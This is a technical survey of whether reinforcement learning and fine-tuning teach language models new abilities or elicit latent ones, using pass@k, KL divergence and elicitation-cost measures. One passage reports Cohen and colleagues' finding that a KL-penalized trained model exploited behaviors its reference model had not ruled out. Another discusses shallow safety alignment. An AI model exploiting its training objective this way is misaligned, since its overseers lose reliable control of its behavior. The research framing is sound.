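Programming problems avoid the need for the judge, because a program that passes every test is hard to produce by guessing. Results on these problems conflict. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing on LiveCodeBench as in math. Wen and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues, who built the model AceReason-Nemotron, found that the trained model kept its lead on a later version of the benchmark as the number of attempts grew, and concluded that the base model had been guessing elsewhere.

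### Benchmarks that are too easy or too familiar

A test can show new learning only if the reference model leaves some problems unsolved. Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with six reinforcement learning algorithms and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. With one attempt at each problem, the base model solved 34.5% and the trained versions 73.5 to 75.6%. With 256 attempts (k = 256), the base model solved 96.2% and the trained versions 96.4 to 97.4%. All six trained versions finished slightly ahead, but the base model had left only 19 problems unsolved, and the largest lead was six problems.

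A harder set of 821 problems left more room for improvement. The base model solved 69.1% of them at k = 256, and the trained versions solved between 67.0% and 69.7%. The best trained version solved about five more problems than the base model, which is too few to separate learning from luck. No trained version solved more than 28.1% on the first attempt, so the training also fell far short of eliciting what the base model could already do.

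Pass@k can also count memorized answers as solutions. If a problem and its answer were in the pretraining data, the base model may occasionally recall the answer, which becomes more likely to happen at least once over many attempts. Another case from Wen and colleagues appears to be an example, though nobody can prove it. The base model used a wrong formula for the volume of a tetrahedron and never worked out the requested distance, but still gave the correct answer, 104. Wen and colleagues note that high scores on the easier sets could come from skill or memory, and that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing Qwen's training data.

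The remedy is to use problems published after the reference model's training data ends. AIME 2025 meets this condition for the Qwen2.5 models, and Wen and colleagues found the largest gap between sound reasoning before and after training on this test. But it is a small test, with only 30 problems a year.

### Solutions that training removes

Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at problems it used to solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues followed one GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter model. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5%. On the held-out problems, pass@1 rose only from 25.1 to 28.3%, and pass@256 fell from 68.3 to 63.9%.

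One cause is that training concentrates probability on a few ways of answering, so the 256 attempts become more alike. If this were the only cause, a higher temperature should bring the lost solutions back. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs varied as much as the base model's, but its scores improved only slightly and stayed below the base model's. Adding a penalty for moving away from the reference model left the score at one attempt about the same and made the score at 128 attempts much worse. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training, instead of the 8 used in earlier runs, helped a little.

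These losses don't help show whether training taught the model anything. A cleaner measure is the number of problems that the trained model solves among those the reference model failed. The unchanged reference model would also solve some of these in a second batch of attempts, so that batch is needed as a control. Only the trained model's excess over the control's count is evidence of new learning.

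### ProRL and training for longer

Several teams report that training did move the limit. In 2025 Liu and colleagues introduced ProRL, which runs reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and adds measures to keep the outputs varied. They claim in their paper's title that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team found new patterns of reasoning after training but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered only one subject, such as math.

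Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested two released ProRL models, each with 1.5 billion parameters. Four of the seven researchers had also worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious reason to be hostile to it. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts per problem in math and up to 16,384 on some puzzles, and counted which solutions the models gained and lost relative to their starting model:

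| Model | Kept | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, first version | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL, second version | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |

On AIME 2024, the starting model reached 93.3% with 8,192 attempts and ProRL 83.3%.

Using 8,192 attempts makes the gains more credible than 256 would, because a problem that a model fails 8,192 times in a row probably has a success rate below 0.04%. Most gains came outside math (31 of the first version's 36), and the clearest examples are in puzzle families such as Boxnet, Dice and Arc 1D. This supports a narrower version of the ProRL claim, that long reinforcement learning can make some problems solvable for the first time, mostly on tasks unlike those the starting model knows well. The trained model also lost roughly four solutions for each one it gained. As with DeepCoder, the starting model had already learned from R1, so these counts cover only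 the last stage of post-training.

### Curriculum training with a teacher

The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) directly contradicts Yue and colleagues. The paper starts from the known weakness of RLVR that a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail.

Their method uses three steps to try to make such problems solvable. First they sample 256 attempts at each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs to solve them. Then they pick a few problems near the limit of what the model can solve, some barely solved and some not solved at all, and fine-tune the model on solutions written by a teacher model. Finally they run ordinary GRPO on problems that are hard but still solvable for the model. They do this three times, using 20 to 43 teacher solutions each time.

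The experiment covered five starting models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. The curriculum raised it by 9.8 points. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem, the curriculum versions solved 226. The totals imply that the curriculum versions also failed in 38 cases where the starting models had succeeded. If the changes were only luck, gains and losses should be about equal, so luck doesn't explain the improvement.

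Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 1.2%, if the attempts are independent. The success rate on some of the 226 problems may have risen from one in 300 attempts to one in 20, which most people would call elicitation.

The low starting scores are a bigger worry. One of the five models is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues trusted to judge competition math. Here it solves 15.2% of MATH500 at the first attempt and 78.2% in 256 attempts. The pretrained Qwen2.5-7B solves 17.7% at the first attempt, about half of the 34.5% that Yue and colleagues measured. Scores this low suggest that something in the setup held the models back, perhaps a token limit that cut answers short. Cai and colleagues report neither the token limit nor the temperature. If answers were cut short, training could have raised the scores by teaching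 the models to finish within the limit. Some of the counts also disagree. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the list of unsolved problems has 86.

Even if the gains hold up, the title credits them to reinforcement learning when they may have come from the teacher. No version in the comparison received the same curriculum without the teacher's solutions, or the teacher's solutions without the reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues had already found that new material from a stronger model works in distillation. The small number of examples is still interesting, because Llama 3.1 8B rose from 73.6 to 88.0% on MATH500 with only 60 solutions in total. Sixty solutions cannot contain much mathematics, so they may have shown the model how to use what it already knew.

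### Fine-tuning on sampled traces

The main method in *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) has a model rewrite expert solutions in its own words and then applies ordinary fine-tuning to the results, with no reinforcement learning. GPT-5 wrote the expert solutions for the chemistry problems. To rewrite a solution, the model repeatedly cuts its draft at a random point and writes a new ending with the expert solution in the prompt. The program keeps the new draft if the model, without the expert solution in its prompt, gives it a higher probability than the old one. After several rounds the text resembles what the model would normally write, and about 94% of the rewritten chemistry solutions are still correct.

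This training raised the first-attempt accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, from 32.8% to 58.3% on 600 held-out chemistry problems. The trained model's pass@k curve stayed above the starting model's across the range plotted. The trained model also solved some problems that the starting model never solved, even at the largest k, with success rates as high as 67.2% and 53.1%. Karan and colleagues conclude that the trained model has "fundamentally stronger capabilities".

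Luck is not a plausible explanation for changes this large. The two percentages match 43 and 34 successes in 64 samples, although the sample size could also have been 128. If the starting model failed all 64 attempts, its true success rate was probably below 4.6%, and a rise from there to 67% is far beyond sampling noise.

The meaning of a zero score depends on the question's format. Some of the chemistry questions are multiple choice with four options. A model guessing at random would get at least one of 16 attempts right 99% of the time. A model that gets all 16 wrong almost certainly favors a wrong option, perhaps because of a mistaken fact or a misread convention, and a single correction could turn its zero into a high score. Other questions ask for a balanced equation in a fixed layout, and a model can fail every attempt just by getting the layout wrong. Karan and colleagues don't say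 which kind the two problems were.

The 1,800 training problems came with solutions by a much stronger model, which offered plenty of new chemistry to learn, so training plausibly taught the starting model some of it. To establish this, a tester would have to give the starting model a few worked examples in its prompt and check that it still fails the same problems.

The rewritten solutions also show a limit of the perplexity test. The model gives their tokens high probability on average, even though it was shown the answer when it wrote them and solved only about a third of the held-out problems without such help. A solution can therefore have low perplexity under a model that would seldom have found it alone.

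## Measuring how far the model moved from its reference (KL divergence)

Pass@k needs a program that can mark answers, and nobody has such a program for politeness or caution. A tester who can read the token probabilities of both models can instead measure how far training moved them apart. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y|x) · ln( q(y|x) / p(y|x) )

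Here q is the trained model, p is the reference model, and the sum runs over every possible reply y to the prompt x. The log-ratio is positive for replies that training made more probable and negative for those it made less probable. The sum weights each log-ratio by how often the trained model writes that reply. The result is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

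Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, interpret the KL divergence as the average evidence that one reply from the trained model gives an observer, who doesn't know which model wrote it, that it came from the trained model and not the reference.

### Estimating KL from samples

Testers can't sum over all possible replies, so they estimate the average from a sample. The method Lambert gives in *Lecture 10* of his post-training course is to generate replies with the trained model, score the same tokens with both models, and subtract one set of scores from the other.

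KL ≈ (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₜ [ ln q(token t of reply i) − ln p(token t of reply i) ]

The inner sum covers one reply, and the average over N replies is the KL per reply. Dividing by the average number of tokens per reply gives the KL per token. Papers often report only the per-token figure, which is hard to interpret without knowing how long the replies are.

This estimate is right on average but very noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes that it can even be negative, which a true KL never is. The paper reduces the noise by computing the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position, instead of using only the token the model sampled. This requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, which commercial model providers rarely provide.

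Training software often uses a third estimate, r − 1 − ln r, where r is p/q for the drawn token. This estimate is never negative, but it is valid only for tokens sampled from the trained model. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on other tokens it doesn't estimate the KL in either direction. Scoring human-written answers with both models therefore gives a plausible number that is not a KL divergence.

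### The least KL that a change of behavior requires

To connect KL with behavior, sort all replies into two groups, those that show the behavior and those that don't. Let a be the reference model's total probability for the behavior and b the trained model's. Merging replies into groups discards information that might help to tell the models apart, so it can't increase the KL. Statisticians call this the data-processing inequality. It follows that

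KL(trained‖reference) ≥ b · ln(b/a) + (1 − b) · ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))

Suppose training raises a behavior from one reply in a million to 90% of replies. The KL must then be at least 0.9 ln(0.9/10⁻⁶) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1 − 10⁻⁶)) ≈ 12.1 nats. Averaged over a 500-token reply, that minimum is only 0.024 nats per token, as if training had made each token about 2.4% more probable. A small per-token KL can therefore accompany a large change in behavior.

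The table gives the minimum for three starting points, each rising to 90%. The last column has the models in the opposite order.

| Frequency under the reference model | KL(trained‖reference) | The same, per token over 500 tokens | KL(reference‖trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.8 nats | 0.008 | 2.2 nats |
| 1 in a million | 12.1 nats | 0.024 | 2.3 nats |
| 1 in a trillion | 24.5 nats | 0.049 | 2.3 nats |

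The minimum KL grows with the logarithm of how rare the behavior was. A tester would find the first behavior within a few hundred attempts and almost certainly never find the third, yet the third requires only about six times as much KL.

The order of the two models determines whose replies the average covers. KL(trained‖reference) is large when the trained model often writes what the reference model hardly ever would. KL(reference‖trained) is large when the trained model has almost stopped writing what the reference model would. The second barely depends on how rare a new behavior was, and would still be only 2.3 nats if the behavior had started at exactly zero, but it is useful for measuring what a model has lost. Lambert cites a study by Shenfeld and colleagues in which this direction, measured on the new task's data, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much models forgot earlier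 abilities. Authors use the labels "forward" and "reverse" inconsistently, so a reader should check the formula.

### What a KL penalty does to probabilities

Preference training and some forms of RLVR maximize the reward minus β times the KL from the reference model. The ideal result, q\*(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x), appeared earlier in the work of Li and Liu. A short rearrangement shows why it is the optimum:

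average reward − β · KL(q‖p) = β · ln Z − β · KL(q‖q\*)

Training can't change Z, so the best it can do is bring the last term to zero by making q equal to q\*.

With a reward of 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct reply by exp(1/β). Raising the probability of a correct reply from one in a million to 90% multiplies the odds by nine million, which takes a β of about 0.06. Correct replies keep their probabilities relative to one another, as do wrong replies, so an ideal run of this kind makes the change with the minimum KL of 12.1 nats.

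The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a reply with probability zero stays at zero however large the reward. Li and Liu say that their account of training as reweighting breaks down here, but Wu and colleagues point out that exact zeros are rare. Sampling is a tighter limit, because real training can reinforce only replies that the model samples. If the model solves a problem once in a million tries, a run that samples 100,000 replies to it has a 90% chance of producing no correct ones.

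The formula also doesn't apply to many current models because their developers drop the KL penalty. According to Lambert, the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 contain no such penalty. His team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. A tester can still measure the KL of these models, but can't assume training kept it low.

### Picking the best of several samples

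Best-of-n selection is a useful comparison because it changes a system's replies without any training. A program samples n replies from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The selected replies follow a new distribution, whose KL from the reference model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Researchers had long treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound.

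Their counterexample is a model with only two possible replies, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. The best of ten samples is good 99.9% of the time. The formula gives 1.40 nats, but the true KL is 0.69 and cannot exceed ln 2 for any n. The formula is accurate when n is not too large and each reply is improbable, which is true of long replies. The formula bounds the KL only in this direction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the KL in the opposite direction by n − 1 − ln n, which is 249 nats at n = 256.

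At n = 256, the bound for KL(selected‖reference) is 4.5 nats. A trained model whose replies have a KL of 4.5 nats is about as far from its reference as a program that picks from 256 samples. The trained model could still do things that 256 samples would not have contained, because 4.5 nats is also enough to raise a behavior from one in 10²¹ to 10%. KL averages the log probability ratio over the trained model's replies, so a large increase that affects only a tenth of replies adds only a tenth of its size to the average.

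### Large KL from format, length and tone

A large KL can also occur without any new ability. Suppose training makes a model open every reply with the same 15-token sentence, and the reference model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.2. The opening alone adds 15 × ln 5 ≈ 24 nats, about twice the minimum for the million-to-one change above. Longer replies also raise KL. If two models differ from their references by the same amount per token and one writes replies four times as long, its KL per reply is four times as large.

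Some of the largest differences between real models are in formatting. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for differences in behavior at the positions where two models disagreed most. The disagreements included whether to write an equation in LaTeX and whether to begin with a Markdown heading, and the method found no behavioral differences more interesting than these.

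Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on math problems in several ways, including fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers and reinforcement learning with GRPO. They measured the KL from the base model on MATH-500 and IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. In the fine-tuned version shown here, the stronger model had answered without its long reasoning mode.

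| Model | KL on MATH-500 | MATH-500 score | AIME 2024 score | KL on IFEval | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 60.4% | 13.0% | 0 | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuned on answers | 0.372 | 77.2% | 16.0% | 0.283 | 41.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.084 | 87.8% | 55.7% | 0.019 | 70.0% |

The fine-tuned model moved more than four times as far from its reference on MATH-500 as the model trained with reinforcement learning, but improved less. On IFEval it moved about 15 times as far and lost 28 points. Reinforcement learning produced larger gains with a smaller KL, so in this experiment a larger KL did not mean a larger gain.

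The small KL also doesn't show that reinforcement learning merely elicited what the base model already had. Huan and colleagues compare next-token distributions, so their figures are presumably averages in nats per token, measured on the trained model's replies. If so, 0.084 adds up to 42 nats over a 500-token solution, which is enough to raise the probability of a behavior from one in 10²⁰ to 90%. Even 0.019 adds up to 9.5 nats, enough to raise it from one in 55,000 to 90%.

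### Where in a reply the models differ

Researchers have also looked at which tokens account for the difference. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin and colleagues had a chat model write a reply, then checked how the base model ranked each token at the same position. The two models usually had the same first choice. They differed mainly on stylistic tokens, such as transitional words and safety disclaimers, and more often early in the reply. Lin and colleagues inferred that base models already know enough to follow instructions, and their study became popular as evidence for elicitation. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the analysis on three model families and found that the base and chat models disagreed most where the base model was uncertain.

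Qi and colleagues reported a related pattern in safety training in 2024. According to *ShallowDefend* (2026), they found that the trained model differs from the base model almost only in the first few tokens of its reply, which researchers call shallow alignment. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, the base model already gives the rest of the refusal a high probability, so the training signal is concentrated in the opening tokens. This is fairly good evidence that training elicited the wording of refusals, but weaker evidence about whether it elicited the decision to refuse, which the model makes in the opening tokens, where the two models differ.

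The first-token pattern depends on how developers train the model. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety before it answers, and reports a KL that stays high throughout replies to safety prompts and very low on general prompts. It interprets the sustained difference as a deep change in the model's reasoning. That may be right, but a model that has learned to write out safety considerations would produce a similar curve even if its judgment had not improved. The model in *ShallowDefend* also assesses a request before deciding how to respond. Its divergence from a version without the safety training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded.

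A mismatched reference can distort these curves. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also found a difference that shrinks over the course of the reply, and reports that the tokens the base model still favored were mostly punctuation and formatting. But it compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the base model of the next release, Llama 3.1, so some of the difference may not come from post-training.

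*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of this shift in reinforcement learning. It compares the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with DAPO, the trained version that Wen and colleagues also tested, and with SimpleRL, which had more restrictive training. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds ln 2. The study avoids KL because, with top-p sampling, a token that the trained model can draw may have zero probability in the base model's shortened list, which leaves the KL undefined.

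On AIME 2024, DAPO's distribution was nearly identical to its base model's at more than 83% of positions, and SimpleRL's at more than 98%. The differences were largest at the start of replies, with a smaller rise at the end. A model fine-tuned on demonstrations differed from the base model at many more positions. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which used Lin and colleagues' method, also found that GRPO changed the base model's token choices much less than fine-tuning did. It attributes much of the fine-tuning shift to changes in what the model says and how it presents it.

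Meng and colleagues then tested whether the few differing positions affected accuracy. They let the base model write solutions, but wherever the two models' distributions differed by more than a threshold, they drew the next token from the trained model. For SimpleRL, about 38 changed tokens per solution (under 4% of the text) raised accuracy from 8% to the trained model's 25%. For DAPO, about 280 changed tokens, or 7.8%, raised it from 8% to 44%. When they instead put 29 base-model tokens into each of SimpleRL's solutions, its accuracy fell back to about 8%.

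They conclude that reinforcement learning steers the model toward solutions the base model could already reach, because where the models differed, more than 80% of DAPO's first choices were among the base model's top three. Only about 5% had a probability below 0.01 under the base model, though they acknowledge that these rare cases may matter for performance.

Even if the base model finds each token plausible, the whole solution may still be very unlikely, because probabilities multiply along a reply. If a solution needed 38 particular tokens and the base model gave each a probability of 0.3, it would choose all of them about once in 10²⁰ attempts. The replacement tokens also came from the trained model, so the experiment shows where the trained model's advantage lies, but not whether the base model would have found those tokens unaided. The pass@k results of Yue and colleagues are better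 evidence that base models can find solutions unaided, since they did reach many of the solutions in those tests.

### What a measured KL rules out

The KL per reply does put a firm upper limit on how often a behavior can occur after training. The inequality above gives this limit if the behavior's frequency in the reference model is known. For a behavior that starts at one in a million, the limit is about 1.2% at a KL of 0.1 nats and about 9.5% at 1 nat. The same KL measurement limits every behavior, including those nobody thought to test.

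The ceiling applies only to the prompts in the sample. An average of 0.02 nats over 1,000 prompts could come from 20 nats on one prompt and zero on the rest, so the average can be small even if the model behaves very differently after a particular request. A tester should look at the largest values as well as the mean.

The ceiling also depends on the reference model's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict human conduct can't confidently rule out actions in unfamiliar situations, even ones the people it imitates would never take. Reinforcement learning can then amplify such an action with only a small increase in KL. They prove a version of this for an idealized predictor, and show that the KL required grows extremely slowly with more training data. They also fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty toward Mixtral-8x7B, and the trained model exploited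 simple behaviors that Mixtral had not ruled out. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

A tester also cannot add up the KL from successive stages of training to get the total. Suppose a base model shows a behavior once in a trillion replies, fine-tuning on demonstrations raises this to one in 1,000, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. The minimum KL is 0.02 nats for the first stage and 5.9 for the second, but 24.5 for the whole process. Adding the two stages would miss most of the distance from the base model, so a claim about the base model needs a KL measured against it.

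The KL divergence alone doesn't determine whether a behavior is new. That depends on *a*, how often the reference model produces the behavior, which a tester can't recover from the KL. A measured 12.1 nats might come from a one-in-a-million skill that became routine, or from a new habit of opening every reply with the same eight words. To distinguish the two, the tester has to sample the reference model and count how often the behavior appears.

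## Counting the examples, parameters and bytes needed to bring a behavior out

A tester who samples the reference model many times and never sees a behavior still doesn't know whether the behavior is absent or only very rare. The tester can also fine-tune the model on a few examples, or train only a few of its parameters, to find the smallest intervention that brings the behavior to a stated level. The size of that intervention is the elicitation cost, and on this view, the smaller it is, the more latent the behavior. This view rests on the premise, stated in Lambert's Interconnects post, that eliciting a behavior is far more efficient than teaching one.

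### Can a thousand examples contain a skill?

Lambert inferred that a skill must have been latent if a little training was enough to bring it out. The inference's weak step is assuming that the training examples were too few to contain the skill.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) describe a learner that is considering 1,024 possible rules and sees an example that only one of them fits. Its uncertainty falls by ten bits, even if the example's label is just yes or no. They use this to explain elicitation. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single example shows which kind of reply the task calls for.

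That explanation assumes the right rule was on the learner's list from the start. But a few examples can also supply something short that the model never had. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the pretraining data of Llama 3 8B ends. The base model correctly answered 8 of 100 direct questions about them. After fine-tuning on one question and answer per event, it answered 65 correctly. These were the same questions it had trained on, so it had memorized the answers, but the facts were new to it. It also improved from 12 to 37 on follow-up questions that required one more step beyond the new fact, such as naming the father of the singer in the news.

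The model needed only 100 short examples to learn 100 news items, but this was still new learning. A small amount of training is evidence that an ability was latent only if what the model can do afterwards is too large to fit into what the training supplied. The news items fit easily into 100 examples, while grade-school arithmetic, English and the habit of planning a solution are much less likely to.

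### LIMA's thousand examples

The 2023 LIMA experiment made the argument from few examples famous. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 750 posts chosen from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and 250 examples written mostly by hand. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged the model's responses as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. They also preferred it to a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

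The 1,000 examples came to about 750,000 tokens, or roughly 560,000 words. That is about the length of *War and Peace*, and enough to teach a model a good deal. Better evidence for elicitation is that the model did well on requests unlike anything in the examples. Of its responses to 20 such requests, Zhou and colleagues rated 45% excellent, 35% acceptable and 20% failures. The evidence from dialogue is stronger. The 1,000 examples were all single exchanges, and adding 30 conversations raised the share of excellent turns from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 of 42 turns to 1 of 46. Thirty conversations are hardly enough to teach a model to converse, and the model could already do it some of the time, so elicitation is the natural reading, though the test covered only ten conversations.

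Zhou and colleagues also found that more data of the same kind did not help. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on increasing amounts of Stack Exchange data, up to 16 times the smallest set, and ChatGPT's grades for its responses stayed flat.

Raghavendra and colleagues suspected that such grades mostly measure style. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. Then they scored both models for accuracy and had GPT-4o pick the better response, using the LIMA team's judge prompt. The tests were GSM8K and SubQA. SubQA questions require two facts in sequence.

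| Fine-tuned on | GSM8K accuracy | GPT-4o preferred it (GSM8K) | SubQA accuracy | GPT-4o preferred it (SubQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | 14.7% | 84.4% | 21% | 20% |
| 1,000 examples of the task | 46.5% | 0.24% | 36% | 57% |

On the math problems, the judge nearly always preferred the model that was wrong far more often. Flat grades from judges are therefore poor evidence that a model can't improve further.

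Accuracy did not level off early. Raghavendra and colleagues fitted scores from four kinds of task and several model families with a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is the score and D is the number of examples. Under this law, each doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor. If b were 10, a thousandfold increase in examples would roughly double the score. The team also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, whereas reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. The total number of mistakes tracked reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors (r² of 0.98 against 0.93 on math), but this difference means little with only four versions of the model per comparison.

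These continued gains refute the superficial alignment hypothesis if it means that performance levels off after a thousand examples, but it is less clear that the models learned anything new. A model that goes from solving a problem in one attempt out of ten to solving it in nine also makes fewer reasoning errors, even though it could already solve the problem. Raghavendra and colleagues allow that their models may have learned to apply reasoning they already had. Testing this would require comparing pass@k for the base and fine-tuned models on the same problems.

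The number of examples is also a poor unit, because an example may be one line or a whole article.

### Counting trained parameters

A tester can avoid the question of how much the examples contain by limiting how much of it can get into the model. The tester freezes the model except for n parameters, trains those on as much data as they like, and sees how much of the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning remains:

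share of gap recovered = (score with n trained parameters − score before training) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before training)

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95%. The share recovered follows a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grows, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. This pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

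At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes. Their positions take almost no extra space, because the program can regenerate the random choice of parameters from a short seed. However large the training set was, fine-tuning can have added no more than about 200 bytes of information to the model. If that change takes a model halfway from failing a task to doing it as well as full fine-tuning allows, most of what the task requires must have been in the model before fine-tuning.

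So few parameters recovered at most 50% of the gap, and less on other tasks. That easy half may also consist largely of format. Donoway and colleagues argue, with a simplified model, that a learner picks up the form of the answer quickly because it carries little information, and acquires the ability more slowly. A base model that knows the answers to multiple-choice questions but replies with a paragraph could close much of the gap by learning to reply with a letter. To avoid counting this early gain as ability, they recommend scoring only the answer tokens.

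The share of the gain from full fine-tuning that is recovered can also make a small effect look large. If full fine-tuning raises a score from 60% to 64%, recovering half the gain means an increase of two percentage points.

### Counting the length of a program

Examples and parameters are different currencies, and a careful prompt uses neither. Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert all of them into bits. They define a task as a set of inputs, with a probability for each, and a rule for scoring outputs. The task complexity at level δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

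C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

The conditional complexity C(T, δ | θ) is the length of the shortest such program when the program may also use the weights θ of a given model. The difference between them is the amount of information that the model holds about the task:

I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

This makes the earlier point about news items precise. A program that answers 100 questions about the news is short with or without a language model, so the model holds little information about the task. A program that solves grade-school word problems in English is presumably very long without a model and may be short with one. A skill should count as latent when the model makes the program much shorter, so a low C(T, δ | θ) is not enough evidence by itself.

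Researchers can estimate the length of the shortest program that solves word problems using a pretrained model, but nobody knows the length of the shortest one that solves them from scratch, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that estimating it is difficult. As a partial substitute, they applied the same adaptation methods to Olmo3-7B with random weights. Their best score on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% when they started from the pretrained model. On IFEval, the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. IFEval includes instructions that a model can satisfy by accident, such as avoiding commas, so about a quarter of the benchmark requires no knowledge of language.

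#### Turning data, adapters and prompts into programs

Each way of adapting a model becomes a Python script with something stored beside it.

- For fine-tuning on examples, the program stores the examples in compressed form. When it runs, it decompresses them a batch at a time and repeats the training.
- For an adapter, a set of small extra matrices that training adds to a frozen model, the program stores the trained numbers, normally at 16 bits each.
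- For a prompt, the program stores the compressed text and puts it in front of every question.

The model itself compresses the examples. A token to which it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 50% takes one bit and one with probability 1% takes 6.6. The more predictable an example is for the model, the fewer bits it takes, down to almost none. Counting bits corrects for the different lengths of examples, but the same example takes more bits with a weak model than with a strong one.

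Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many programs of each kind on three open models and kept the best score at each length. Prompts scored best at the shortest lengths, fine-tuning on a subset of the data at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest. Retraining only the output layer, which other researchers had proposed as a test for superficial knowledge, produced programs that were neither short nor accurate.

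#### What the programs achieved

With no adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Most of the program is not about math, because the Python script alone takes 354 to 463 bytes in programs of this kind. That leaves about 80 to 190 bytes for the examples. In translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits (499 bytes) raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

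Raising the same 32-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score further, to 78.4%, took a program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long, and even the longest programs did not do substantially better.

After post-training, a model needs a much shorter program to get close to its best score. Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. Once it was post-trained, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved its scores. Post-training also raised the best score on GSM8K for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 58.4% with any program to 82.8%.

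Those 24 points might reflect new learning, since even retraining the whole model on math problems did not produce them. But post-training may not account for all of them, because the pretrained checkpoint comes from the end of the first stage of pretraining. SmolLM3's developers then trained it on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training, which used only 37.5 billion. The measured effect of post-training therefore includes the effect of that extra pretraining. The post-training data of both models also included the training sets for GSM8K and IFEval, or questions derived from them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the drop in the number of bytes needed, and they ran two other tasks for comparison.

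#### Upper bounds and uncounted libraries

No procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so each of these lengths is only that of the shortest program found so far, and the true minimum may be far lower. SmolLM3's pretrained version reached its best GSM8K score only with programs of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. Three billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits, so these programs were evidently complete retrained copies of the model. Yet the whole training set compresses to only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, according to the same paper. A program that stored the compressed data and repeated the training run exactly would produce the same weights at less than a thousandth of the length.

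A short program that works proves that few bytes are enough to bring the behavior out, but a long one doesn't prove that many are needed, because the tester may have missed a shorter one. These bounds are therefore better at establishing elicitation than at establishing teaching.

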